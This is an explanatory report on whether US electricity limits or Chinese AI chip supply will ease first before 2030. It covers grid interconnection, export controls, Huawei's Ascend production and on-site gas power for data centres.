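# US power limits and Chinese AI chip output to 2030: which eases first

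## Power limits, chip limits and how to compare them

Training and running large AI models takes electricity and accelerators, which are chips built for AI work. In the mid-2020s, American companies had priority access to the world's best accelerators (Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan) but struggled to find sites with enough electricity to run them. Chinese companies could draw on a much larger grid, but US export controls have restricted their access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, cannot make enough of its own.

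A country is *power-bound* when it has more accelerators than it can supply with electricity. It is *chip-bound* when it has more powered data-centre space than accelerators to fill it. Both limits are changing, which raises the questions of which will ease first and whether China could then overtake the US. Power is measured in gigawatts and chip supply in number of chips, so comparing the two limits requires converting them to a common unit.

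### Electricity at the site

A gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, is the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity delivered over time. One gigawatt running all year delivers 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours. Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, an average of 1 GW, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that the world's data centres used 415 TWh in 2024. Dividing that by 8.76 gives an average of about 47 GW.

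Averages hide the difficulty, though. A grid has to meet demand in its worst hour, and it can have plenty of energy to sell over a year and still no room for another gigawatt on the hottest afternoon of July. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives a striking figure for this. If data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the US grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity. A quarter of a percent of a year is about 22 hours. (Ostrovsky adds that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it.)

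Accelerators take less than half of the power a data centre draws. For a site built around Nvidia's GB200 servers, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.53 to cover the other parts of each server, then by 1.14 for switches and other computing equipment, which gives the *IT load*. Multiplying that by 1.4, for cooling, lighting and electrical losses, gives the load of the whole site, 2.44 times the power of the chips. An accelerator that draws 1,000 watts, the typical figure in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), therefore needs about 2.4 kilowatts (kW) at the site boundary. The biggest cloud companies' buildings are more efficient, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database assumes 1.2 for them instead of 1.4, which lowers the figure to about 2.1 kW. A "1 GW data centre" may need anything from 1 to 1.4 GW of supply, depending on whether the 1 GW refers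 to the whole site or only the IT load.

Some power figures are calculated from chip sales. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 GW if they all ran at full power at once. It multiplied sales by rated power and then by 2.5 for overheads. The estimate is not evidence for or against a power shortage, because it counts chips sitting in warehouses as well as those in use.

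To join the grid, a large data centre applies to the local utility, which models how the new load would affect lines and transformers at peak demand and when equipment fails. If something would overload, someone has to pay for an upgrade and build it. The site also needs a substation to lower the voltage before the utility can switch it on. New power plants go through a similar process before they can sell into the grid, and both processes are called *interconnection*. Interconnection can delay a data centre even where the region has spare generation.

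*Behind-the-meter* power lets a developer avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity at the data centre, usually with gas turbines, and feeding it straight to the site. Ostrovsky writes that AI companies turned to it because grid connections had become their bottleneck. Developers often use it only until they can connect to the grid. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, was to start on its own gas plant and connect later. Most data centres also have rows of diesel generators outside, but these are for emergencies. Epoch AI reckons that a gigawatt of them could reach the threshold for major US air-pollution permits after a few hours of running.

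### From wafer to working accelerator

An accelerator is sold as a *package* containing several pieces of silicon. The *logic die* does the arithmetic, and stacks of memory dies beside it, called *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), supply it with data. Both sit on an interposer, a base layer with thousands of fine wires that connect them. Nvidia's Blackwell package has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so counting logic dies instead of packages doubles the number of "chips". Here, a *unit* means one package.

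Chip manufacturing starts with a silicon wafer, normally 300 mm across. The factory coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, etches the pattern into the material beneath, and repeats this layer after layer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the number of steps in the hundreds. A second facility usually cuts the wafer into dies, tests them, packages the good ones and tests them again. The packaged chips then go into servers.

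Defects fall evenly across a wafer, so the share of working dies, the *yield*, drops exponentially as the die gets larger. In its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI calculates that if a 137 mm² phone chip yields 70%, an 800 mm² die with the same density of defects yields 12%. By the same arithmetic, a 400 mm² die would yield about 35%. A manufacturer with an immature process therefore gets nearly three times as much usable silicon by building a big chip out of two halves, which is probably why Huawei reduced its die size from about 665 mm² in its 2025 accelerator to about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950.

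To see how wafers become accelerators, suppose a factory finishes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and half the dies work. Those 30,000 good dies fill 15,000 two-die packages. If 90% of the packages pass their final test, the factory gets 13,500 accelerators and loses the good dies and memory in the other 1,500 packages. But suppose each package needs eight HBM stacks and the factory can get only 80,000. It then fills only 10,000 packages, which yield 9,000 accelerators. That leaves 10,000 good logic dies unused, so more logic wafers would not increase output.

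Some chip inputs are much scarcer than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components data estimates that in 2025 the four biggest US designers used about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic capacity. Production also takes time. For Huawei, Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator, so wafers started in the autumn count toward the next year's output.

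### The central relation

The two limits meet in one line:

**computing capacity added in a year = min(P ÷ p, N) × c**

Here P is the power added that year, p is the power each accelerator needs, including its share of cooling and networking, N is the number of accelerators available from any source, and c is the computing capacity of each accelerator. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities.

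A hypothetical country that adds 10 GW of power and needs 2 kW per accelerator can run 5 million accelerators. The 2 kW is close to the real figures above. If 6 million accelerators arrive, 1 million sit idle for lack of power. The country is then power-bound, so another gigawatt would let it run 500,000 more accelerators, but another million accelerators would also sit idle. If only 4 million arrive, they all run, drawing 8 GW and leaving 2 GW unused. The country is then chip-bound, and more power would not let it run more accelerators.

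A power-bound country can keep adding computing after its power supply stops growing if its chips become more efficient. Its computing equals P × (c ÷ p), or gigawatts multiplied by computing per watt. If next year's accelerator does 40% more work on the same 2 kW, the same 10 GW yields 40% more computing. Epoch AI reports roughly that yearly improvement for leading chips, although its own example, a threefold gain between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its B200 of 2024, works out to about 32% a year. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. That is the manufacturer's own figure, but even half of it would increase computing more than doubling the power supply would.

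For a chip-bound country, the relation reduces to N × c, and power per chip drops out. With 4 million accelerators and 10 GW, for example, each accelerator could draw 2.5 kW instead of 2 kW without leaving any idle. Huawei makes up for weak chips by wiring hundreds of them into one machine. This requires extra switches and optical links that also use power, which is reasonable if there is electricity to spare.

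The relation simplifies by treating a country as one big site. In practice, spare power in one province can't run chips in another, and one company can have accelerators in storage while its neighbour has an empty data hall. An owner short of power can also unplug old accelerators to make room for new ones, so P should include the power this frees. The relation shows only which of the two runs out first, so a power-bound country doesn't necessarily have plenty of chips. According to Epoch AI, leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

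### Counting in H100-equivalents

The usual unit for c is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Analysts calculate a chip's H100e by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Huawei's Ascend 950 is about 0.5 H100e.

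Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures chips in H100e throughout, but calls the unit an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. The unit's most serious omission is probably memory bandwidth, because a chip reaches its peak speed only while data arrives fast enough. The standard example is the H20, which Nvidia designed for China with low arithmetic speed, to satisfy the export rules, but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's newsletter *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 1.5 million H20s as just 224,000 H100e, yet judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference, the work of running a finished model. Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same H100e rating because they share a compute die, but one moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory and the other moves 4.

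The unit also leaves out networking and software. Each of the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's current racks can send data to the others at 900 gigabytes a second, but to chips in other racks at only 100, so the same chips do less on a job that spans several racks. Epoch AI cites a test in which identical Nvidia hardware produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one piece of software for running models and 9,228 with another.

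Some of these errors favour Nvidia and others favour Huawei. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak 4-bit arithmetic of the higher-bandwidth Ascend 950 but only twice its memory bandwidth, so H100e can understate Huawei on work that depends heavily on memory bandwidth. H100e can also overstate Huawei, because Huawei's software is less mature. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, so corrections of this size cannot change which country is ahead, though they could if the two countries ever came close to parity.

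### Three events that "flip" can mean

A "flip" between the two countries may mean any of three events: the United States stops being power-bound, China stops being chip-bound, or China adds more computing capacity in a year than the United States does, which is the *compute crossover*. Each can happen without the others, as the table illustrates with more invented numbers. Every accelerator in the table needs 2 kW.

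| Case | United States | US adds | China | China adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 GW; 6 million accelerators at 6 H100e | 30 million H100e | 10 GW; 1 million accelerators at 1 H100e | 1 million H100e |
| US builds more power | 14 GW; the rest unchanged | 36 million H100e | Unchanged | 1 million H100e |
| China gets more chips | As at the start | 30 million H100e | 10 GW; 6 million accelerators at 1 H100e | 5 million H100e |
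| China gets more and much better chips | As at the start | 30 million H100e | 10 GW; 4 million accelerators at 8 H100e | 32 million H100e |

With 14 GW, the United States can power 7 million accelerators but has only 6 million to install, so it is no longer power-bound, and its lead has grown. When China gets 6 million weak chips, it has more than it can power, so it is no longer chip-bound, even though it adds a sixth of what the United States adds. In the last row, the crossover happens while China still has 2 GW unused and the United States still has a million accelerators without power.

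A limit can also ease for bad reasons. If a memory shortage cut American deliveries to 4.5 million accelerators, the United States would no longer be power-bound, but it would add less computing than before. Likewise, China would no longer be chip-bound if it stopped building data centres.

The crossover refers to yearly additions. The installed total, meaning everything added so far minus what owners have retired, responds more slowly. Suppose the United States has 100 million H100e installed and adds 30 million a year, while China has 10 million and adds 32 million. China gains 2 million a year on the United States and needs 45 years to catch up. Fast growth in additions shortens the lag a great deal. Worldwide additions have doubled about every nine months since 2024, which means they grow about 2.5-fold each year. At that pace, the latest year's additions make up 60% of everything ever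 installed, and the latest two years' additions make up 84%. If growth slows, older chips remain a significant share of the total for longer.

Published totals can also include chips that are not running or are in another country. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, which may be before they are switched on, and does not subtract retired chips, so its totals will exceed the computing in service in a country short of power. Location is a bigger problem for China. ChinaTalk put the computing available to Chinese users at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese-designed chips supplied about 0.9 million of that, and legal imports and smuggling roughly 0.45 million each. The remaining million or so, the least certain part of the estimate, was capacity that Chinese companies use remotely in data centres abroad. Those chips run on other countries' electricity,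 so spare power in China does not affect their number.

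## Up to the end of 2025: how each country met its limit

### Flat demand and a slow queue

U.S. electricity demand grew only 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026). The population and the economy kept growing, but more efficient equipment and a shift from manufacturing to services offset the effect, according to the agency's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025). Between 2020 and 2025 demand grew 1.7% a year, mainly because of data centres, though the rate is slightly inflated because 2020 was a low point. Generation reached a record 4,430 TWh in 2025, up 2.8% on the year before, according to the agency's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*. The increase was about 120 TWh, or an average of 14 GW over the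 year.

The country had built faster than that before, adding a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. But after fifteen years without demand growth, utilities had little reason to keep building ahead of demand, and connecting a new plant had become much slower.

A typical power plant that opened in 2008 took 22 months to go from applying for a grid connection to operating, according to *Queued Up* (2025), an annual survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory by Rand, Manderlink and colleagues. The typical wait rose to 36 months for plants that opened in 2015 and 55 months for those that opened in 2024.

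Federal regulators designed the interconnection process in 2003 to handle a few large power plants at a time, as Seel (2025) explains in slides from the same laboratory, also called *Queued Up*. Solar, wind and battery developers propose many smaller plants, and applications surged between 2013 and 2023. Many grid operators studied applications one by one in the order they arrived. Developers often had to join the queue to find out what a connection would cost, so many joined with projects they might never build. When a project dropped out, engineers might have to redo the studies for those behind it. Only 19% of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2019 were running by the end of 2024. Cost explains some of the dropouts. Connection took 5–10% of the budget for completed solar projects, but 20–40% for those that withdrew.

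By the end of 2023 the queue held nearly 2,600 GW, about twice the combined capacity of the country's power plants. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, had stopped reviewing new applications in 2022 and did not plan to resume until 2026. Federal reforms then required grid operators to study projects in groups and to demand larger deposits and proof that developers controlled their sites. By the end of 2025 the queue had shrunk to 2,061 GW, according to the American Public Power Association's report on the laboratory's next survey, but the wait still exceeded five years in the regions with data. Those waits mostly reflect the old rules, because a plant that opened in 2025 had typically applied around 2020.

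Data centres apply to utilities through a separate process, which the survey does not cover. The queue for power plants still affects them, because a utility that is short of generation can't promise much power to a new customer.

### Epoch AI's 2024 analysis

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the largest AI training runs could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030. On that trend, a run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 5,000 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of the time. Meta's run needed 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts of power.

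Epoch AI expected the 2030 run to use 5,000 times the compute of Meta's but about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 GW. It expected chips to become four times as efficient by then, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24.

Epoch AI thought a single campus might reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so the largest training runs would probably have to be spread over several sites. It put total US data centre capacity at about 40 GW and assumed 15% growth a year, in line with utilities' plans and outside forecasts, which gave 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI. A company that held a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run would have 8 GW, with a range of 2 to 45 GW.

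Chips looked a little less restrictive than power. Epoch AI projected that factories could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, over four times what the trend required. It concluded that power would probably limit training first and chip manufacturing second. This order was a best guess because the estimate for chips ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents and overlapped heavily with the range for power.

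Long lead times were a bigger obstacle to more power than money. A gas plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that used a kilowatt cost about $17,000. New transmission lines took about ten years, connections for power plants about five and large transformers up to two. Epoch AI therefore assumed, conservatively, that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast.

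It also called power the "more malleable" of the two limits. Many companies can build power plants, and the US had managed large expansions before, so suppliers might add 100 GW with three to five years' notice. Few companies can make or package advanced chips. If both judgments were right, power would bind first but also be the easier limit to relax.

The analysis was about the largest single training run in 2030, so events in 2025 could not show whether it was right. Its explanation of why power would be slow to arrive is easier to check.

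### Signs of a power shortage in 2025

Grid supply to US data centres rose 25% in 2025 to about 64.4 GW, nearly three times the 2020 level, according to 451 Research in S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). The count includes cryptocurrency mines and appears to measure what sites can draw rather than what they use on average, since TechSpot reports that US data centres consumed 183 TWh in 2024, an average of only 21 GW.

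A rise of 25% is about 13 GW in one year. At 2.4 kW each, that would run 5.4 million accelerators, more than the 4.5 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold worldwide in 2025. But some of the new supply went to ordinary cloud computing and cryptocurrency, and other companies sold accelerators too. National totals also don't show whether power was available at the right site in the right month. Prices and companies' own accounts are better evidence of whether power was short.

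PJM's region includes northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centres in the country. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year, and the price rises when PJM expects capacity to be scarce. For the year that began in June 2024, the price was $28.92 per megawatt-day. PJM reported that the July 2025 auction for 2026/27 reached the cap that federal regulators had approved, $329.17. The next auction, in December, reached a cap of $333.44 and still left the region 6,623 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025).

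Without the cap, the December price would have been $529.80, as the electricity supplier Calpine Energy Solutions noted in *PJM's 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025). PJM had raised its peak demand forecast by 5,250 MW, including 5,100 MW for data centres. Only 774 MW of new or upgraded generation took part in the auction.

These prices are evidence of expected scarcity between 2026 and 2028. They depend on demand forecasts that may include data centres nobody will build, and they don't prove that any site went without electricity in 2025. They also wouldn't deter an AI company. At $333.44 per megawatt-day, capacity for a gigawatt costs about $122 million a year, while the accelerators a gigawatt can run cost nearly $17 billion, assuming each draws 2.4 kW and costs about $40,000.

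On Amazon's earnings call in July 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy called power "the single biggest constraint" and said chips were a problem "off and on", CIO Dive reported. By the autumn Amazon was telling investors that it was "not constrained in any way in buying Nvidia", as quoted in Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*.

The best-known account came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman around the end of October. TechRadar quoted Nadella as saying that Microsoft had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". The longer quotation in Redmond Magazine (2025) is slightly different. In it, Nadella said that a company unable to finish buildings quickly enough near power might end up with idle chips, then added, "In fact, that is my problem today." Nadella said Microsoft lacked "warm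 shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers.

So the shortage was partly in construction, because a company can't use the power available at a substation until its building is finished. Local opposition also slowed some projects. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted at least $156 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025.

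Nadella gave no numbers, so Microsoft could have had thousands of idle chips or hundreds of thousands. Cloud companies also have some incentive to tell investors that supply rather than demand limits their sales. Even so, two of the largest buyers of accelerators said the same thing within a few months of each other, and one of them admitted to owning expensive hardware that it couldn't use. Microsoft, at least, was limited by power, and the evidence for the country as a whole is good but less direct.

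### What the export controls blocked

China's shortage of chips came largely from decisions by the American and Dutch governments. The most important predates the AI boom. The finest chip patterns require *extreme ultraviolet* (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, ordered one in 2018. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019 and never renewed it, so SMIC had to keep using the older technology, *deep ultraviolet* (DUV) lithography.

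Later controls covered finished chips, factory equipment and memory. Each left something for Chinese companies to buy.

| Date | Measure | What it blocked | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dutch refusal to renew ASML's licence | EUV machines | DUV machines |
| 2020 | US rule on foreign factories that use American technology | TSMC's production for Huawei | TSMC's production for other Chinese companies |
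| October 2022 | US controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia's A100 and H100; TSMC's production of similar chips for any Chinese customer; American tools for advanced Chinese factories | Nvidia's A800 and H800, with slower links between chips; many foreign tools |
| 2023 | Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | ASML's newer DUV scanners; some advanced Japanese tools | Older DUV scanners, for many factories |
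| October 2023 | Tighter US limits on chip performance | A800 and H800 | Nvidia's H20, with much less arithmetic speed |
| December 2024 | US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | New HBM from Samsung and other foreign makers | Stacks delivered before the deadline; HBM inside chips that were still legal to sell |

The equipment controls also had gaps because the US usually exempted Dutch and Japanese companies from new rules, assuming their governments would adopt similar ones. Those governments often took six months to do so, and sometimes never did, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Chinese factories used the gaps to buy years' worth of tools. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer.

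China also kept receiving finished chips. Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). In April 2025 the US began to require a licence for the H20, which froze orders. In July Nvidia said the government would grant licences.

### How SMIC prints 7 nm chips without EUV

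SMIC's best processes are "7 nm-class", a label for a generation of chipmaking rather than the size of anything on the chip. The finest wires in such a process are about 40 nm apart, measured centre to centre, and the silicon fins that form the transistors are about 30 nm apart. A DUV scanner uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Even with a layer of water under the lens to sharpen the image, it can't print lines much less than 80 nm apart in one exposure. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print the 40 nm pattern directly.

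To get 40 nm from a machine that can print 80 nm, the factory uses the first pattern as scaffolding for a finer one:

1. The scanner prints parallel lines 80 nm apart, and an etching machine transfers them into a temporary layer.
2. Another machine coats the wafer with a thin, even film, which covers the tops and sides of the lines.
3. An etch that cuts straight down strips the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of every line.
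4. A different etch removes the lines themselves. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, so the wafer now has twice as many features, 40 nm apart.
5. The factory etches the layer below, with the walls as its mask.

Doing the coating and etching twice divides the spacing by four, so lines 120 nm apart can produce fins 30 nm apart. The method makes only parallel lines, so the scanner has to expose the wafer again with one or more extra masks to mark where to cut the lines to form a circuit. For irregular patterns, such as the holes that connect one layer of wires to another, the factory splits the design among several masks, then prints and etches each in turn.

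If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, a scanner can finish that layer on only a third as many wafers a day. The factory also needs more coating, etching and inspection machines, and each wafer spends longer in production.

Yield falls for two reasons. Each exposure has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, or wires will short together or fail to connect. Each extra step can also ruin a die through a stray particle or an uneven etch. If 100 extra steps each spoil 0.1% of the dies, the factory loses nearly 10% of its output.

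Blablová and Rahman cite reports that SMIC's yield at 7 nm is below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC. Repeated patterning can't explain the whole gap, because TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips with DUV. TSMC had more experience and could buy any tool it wanted. The comparison is rough, since yield depends on the size and design of the chip.

Patel and colleagues write that SMIC gave only a small share of its advanced capacity to Huawei's large accelerator dies because smaller phone processors made better business sense. SMIC could use DUV to go beyond 7 nm if someone were willing to pay for the low throughput and yield.

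### TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory

Huawei had obtained a large stock of dies from TSMC, so it did not have to rely on SMIC in 2024 and 2025. The orders came through Sophgo, a Chinese company that TSMC was still willing to supply. Investigators who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B found that its processor matched the chips TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped the shipments, reported the matter to the authorities and said it had followed the rules. It faced a US investigation and a possible fine of more than $1 billion.

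Epoch AI values the wafers at about $500 million. Blablová and Rahman estimate the number of dies at over 2 million, and Patel and colleagues estimate it at more than 2.9 million. An Ascend 910B contains one of these dies, and the more powerful 910C contains two.

Huawei also needed HBM, and the US gave plenty of warning before restricting it. Officials and the press had discussed a ban for months before the government announced it on 2 December 2024, and companies had until 31 December to comply. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator companies, so it had spare stock and willing buyers in China. Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, according to Patel and colleagues, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. A 910C carries eight stacks, so this was enough for 1.6 million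 chips before any losses in packaging.

Some HBM still reached China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues say two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, shipped it attached to non-functional chips. They believe the trade stopped after they exposed it, because the companies' revenues returned to normal. Epoch AI estimates the quantity from unexplained jumps in the two companies' revenues, and calls its estimate highly speculative.

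### What Huawei's 2025 output measured

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 for the year, up from 507,000 in 2024. Both analyses use the same count of 13 million HBM stacks, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the figure is right. In July, Blablová and Rahman had cited a reported target of only 400,000.

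Whatever the exact total, Huawei assembled most of its output from foreign parts. The 805,000 units included 653,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 152,000 910Bs, which have one, for a total of about 1.46 million dies. Most of the 2024 units were 910Bs, so they contained at most about 0.76 million dies, which brings the total in finished products to 2.2 million. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, so Huawei would have used nearly 2.8 million dies to make them. The 2.9 million dies from TSMC, if that estimate is right, could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in both years.

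In practice, SMIC made some of the dies, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues still expected the dies from TSMC to last for up to nine more months. SMIC's output was also growing. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could have built 1.175 million units in 2025 if it had had enough memory for all the logic dies available to it.

Chinese factories contributed much less of the memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Its production figures for late 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei used about 7.6 million of them, after packaging losses. CXMT, China's main memory maker, had shipped little HBM by then. With no stockpile and only CXMT's memory, China could have built very few 910Cs in 2025, however many logic dies SMIC made.

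The estimate of 800,000 therefore shows how many accelerators Huawei could assemble while its foreign parts lasted, which is more than China could make on its own. Huawei had used most of its foreign memory by the end of the year.

### The two shortages in December 2025

The United States had most of the world's AI computing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. The largest US companies could buy more AI chips, but at least one had chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in.

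China had the opposite problem. Huawei's 2025 output came to about 0.55 million H100-equivalents on paper, based on the chip specifications that Blablová and Rahman list. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, still ran most of its models on Western hardware, and that its use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model. In trade talks with Washington, Chinese officials asked for looser controls on HBM rather than for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, which suggests that they too saw memory as the tightest limit. In December President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, but this came too late to affect that year's supply.

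Electricity was far less of a constraint. China generated about 10,000 TWh in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States, and added over 400 GW of generating capacity that year, most of it solar and wind. Solar and wind farms produce well below their rated capacity on average, and many are far from the big cities. But even at 3 kW per chip, a high estimate, all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 would have needed only about 2.4 GW.

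## 2026 in the United States: on-site power plants and faster grid connections

At the end of 2025, US developers were short of grid connections and finished buildings. In 2026 many of them stopped waiting for the grid and generated their own electricity, while federal regulators tried to speed up connections. The on-site plants were soon powering AI chips, but most of the new grid rules were still proposals in December.

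Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in the spring 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the United States would add about 20 GW of data centre capacity that year. His estimate covers only the IT load, so the sites would need roughly 25 GW of supply. Patel expects about half of new capacity to be behind the meter by the end of the decade, even though on-site power almost always costs more than grid power.

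### Which machines developers buy

Most on-site plants burn natural gas. The most efficient design, the combined-cycle plant, costs about $1,500 per kilowatt. It uses a heavy-duty turbine to drive one generator and the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam that drives another. Only three companies make these turbines, and in early 2026 Google was paying deposits on machines for 2028 and 2029. When Elon Musk complained that the blades for one turbine had delivery times beyond 2030, Patel suggested buying less efficient equipment instead.

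*Aeroderivative* turbines are aircraft engines adapted to drive generators, and some are small enough to arrive on trailers. Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner, has entered this market and is working with Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's Abilene site. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like a lorry's engine, and can run on gas or diesel. About ten companies make suitable engines, and Patel thinks carmakers' suppliers could convert spare factories to produce more. The cloud company Nebius is using ship engines to power a Microsoft data centre in New Jersey.

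Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit little of the pollution that air permits cover. Patel estimates that they cost slightly more than a combined-cycle plant and says Bloom Energy, a leading supplier, can expand production quickly. Patel tracks 16 makers of gas-fired generating equipment, and this number of suppliers is why smaller machines can arrive sooner than heavy-duty turbines.

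A data centre that relies on its own power plant also has to buy spare generators. Suppose a site needs 400 MW at least 99.7% of the time, and each generator is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. The generator sizes below are roughly those of large units on the market.

| Machine | Size of each | Needed to supply 400 MW | Installed | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
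| Reciprocating engine | 20 MW | 20 | 25 | 100 MW |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 50 MW | 8 | 11 | 150 MW |
| Heavy-duty turbine | 400 MW | 1 | 2 | 400 MW |

At $1,500 per kilowatt, the pair of heavy-duty turbines costs $3,000 per kilowatt of dependable capacity. Engines at an assumed $2,000 per kilowatt would cost $2,500 on the same basis, so they can be cheaper despite their higher list price. Fuel cells come in modules of less than a megawatt, so one failure hardly matters. Even full power 99.7% of the time leaves about 26 hours a year without it, so the site's operator would still want batteries, diesel generators or a grid connection.

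Solar panels with batteries need neither gas turbines nor a pipeline, but they take a lot of equipment. In a sunny state, panels average about a quarter of their rated output, so a steady 1 GW requires at least 4 GW of panels. Covering 14 hours of darkness requires 14 GWh of batteries. At an assumed $1,000 per kilowatt for panels and $250 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the total is $7,500 per kilowatt of steady supply. Sunlight is free, but several cloudy days would empty the batteries, so the site would probably keep gas generators as well.

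### Why buyers accept expensive electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that doubling the price of its power would raise that to about $1.50. Patel therefore argues that paying as much as $3,500 per kilowatt for generation, instead of $1,500, would add only a few cents to the cost of an hour of GPU time.

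The extra cost of on-site power is small compared with the owner's margin on each chip. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.7 kW at the site boundary once cooling and other overheads are included, so an extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds $3,400 per chip. That comes to 4.6 cents an hour over 20 years at 10% interest, or about 10 cents if the owner has to pay off the power plant in five years, along with the chips. AI companies were signing two- and three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, which left the owner a margin of about a dollar.

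Delay costs much more. A gigawatt of AI computing rents for $10–13 billion a year, according to figures in the same interview. The site needs about 1.25 GW of supply, so the more expensive plant adds $2.5 billion to the site's cost. The owner recovers that if the plant lets the site open two to three months sooner. This assumes the chips would otherwise sit idle, and a company that can postpone buying them loses less from a delay.

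### Permits, fuel, labour and reliability

Patel's calculation shows that buyers will pay for speed, but obstacles such as air permits can keep them from getting it. According to Patel, Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the first to run a big AI site on behind-the-meter gas. It started in Memphis, then built a larger plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

In 2025 xAI brought turbines on trailers to Southaven, Mississippi, and started running them before it had an air permit. State regulators treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without one. Environmental groups argued that federal law required a permit from the start. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 turbines for long-term use. The exemption saved xAI months but left it open to lawsuits, and a developer can't count on every state to grant one. Patel thinks Musk would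 choose Texas if he could start again, because it has less red tape, and says the Trump administration has made air permits much easier to get.

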